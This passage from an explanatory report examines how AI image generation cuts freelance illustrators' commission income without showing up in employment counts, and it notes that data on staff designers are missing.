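These results conflict less than they seem to, because an illustrator can lose a lot of income without losing a job. Suppose an illustrator teaches part-time and also has 40 commissions a year at $300 each, or $12,000 in total. If clients generate ten of those pictures themselves and pay 10 per cent less for the rest, the illustrator earns 30 × $270 = $8,100 from commissions, about a third less than before. No employer has laid anybody off, and a household survey would still count the illustrator as employed. Only a survey of self-employed earnings could detect the loss, and even there it might not show up in the average for all artists.

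The evidence that AI replaces paid work is strongest for small commissions and single pictures, such as the social media images that several people told Adobe their clients now generate themselves. There is weaker evidence that design work for a client is safer. GigRadar's figures on work that needs a live person support this, as do the freelancers whose clients forbid AI. But the fall in large Upwork budgets is evidence against it, and the survey's artists chose to take part, so they may not be representative.

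The biggest gap in the evidence concerns designers on a company's permanent staff. Raymond and Dillon followed the hiring of programmers before and after their employers bought Copilot, but none of these studies does the same for staff designers and image generators. Politano's counts are by industry, so a graphic designer at a bank counts as a bank employee. National data on artists combine staff designers with people in very different jobs, and Adobe changed the source for its count of job advertisements halfway through.

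Freelance figures can't fill this gap. When a company stops commissioning pictures from freelancers, it may give the work to its own designers, who can now produce more of it with AI, or let its marketing staff generate the pictures, which makes the designers less necessary. Either way, the only change on Upwork is one fewer job advertisement.
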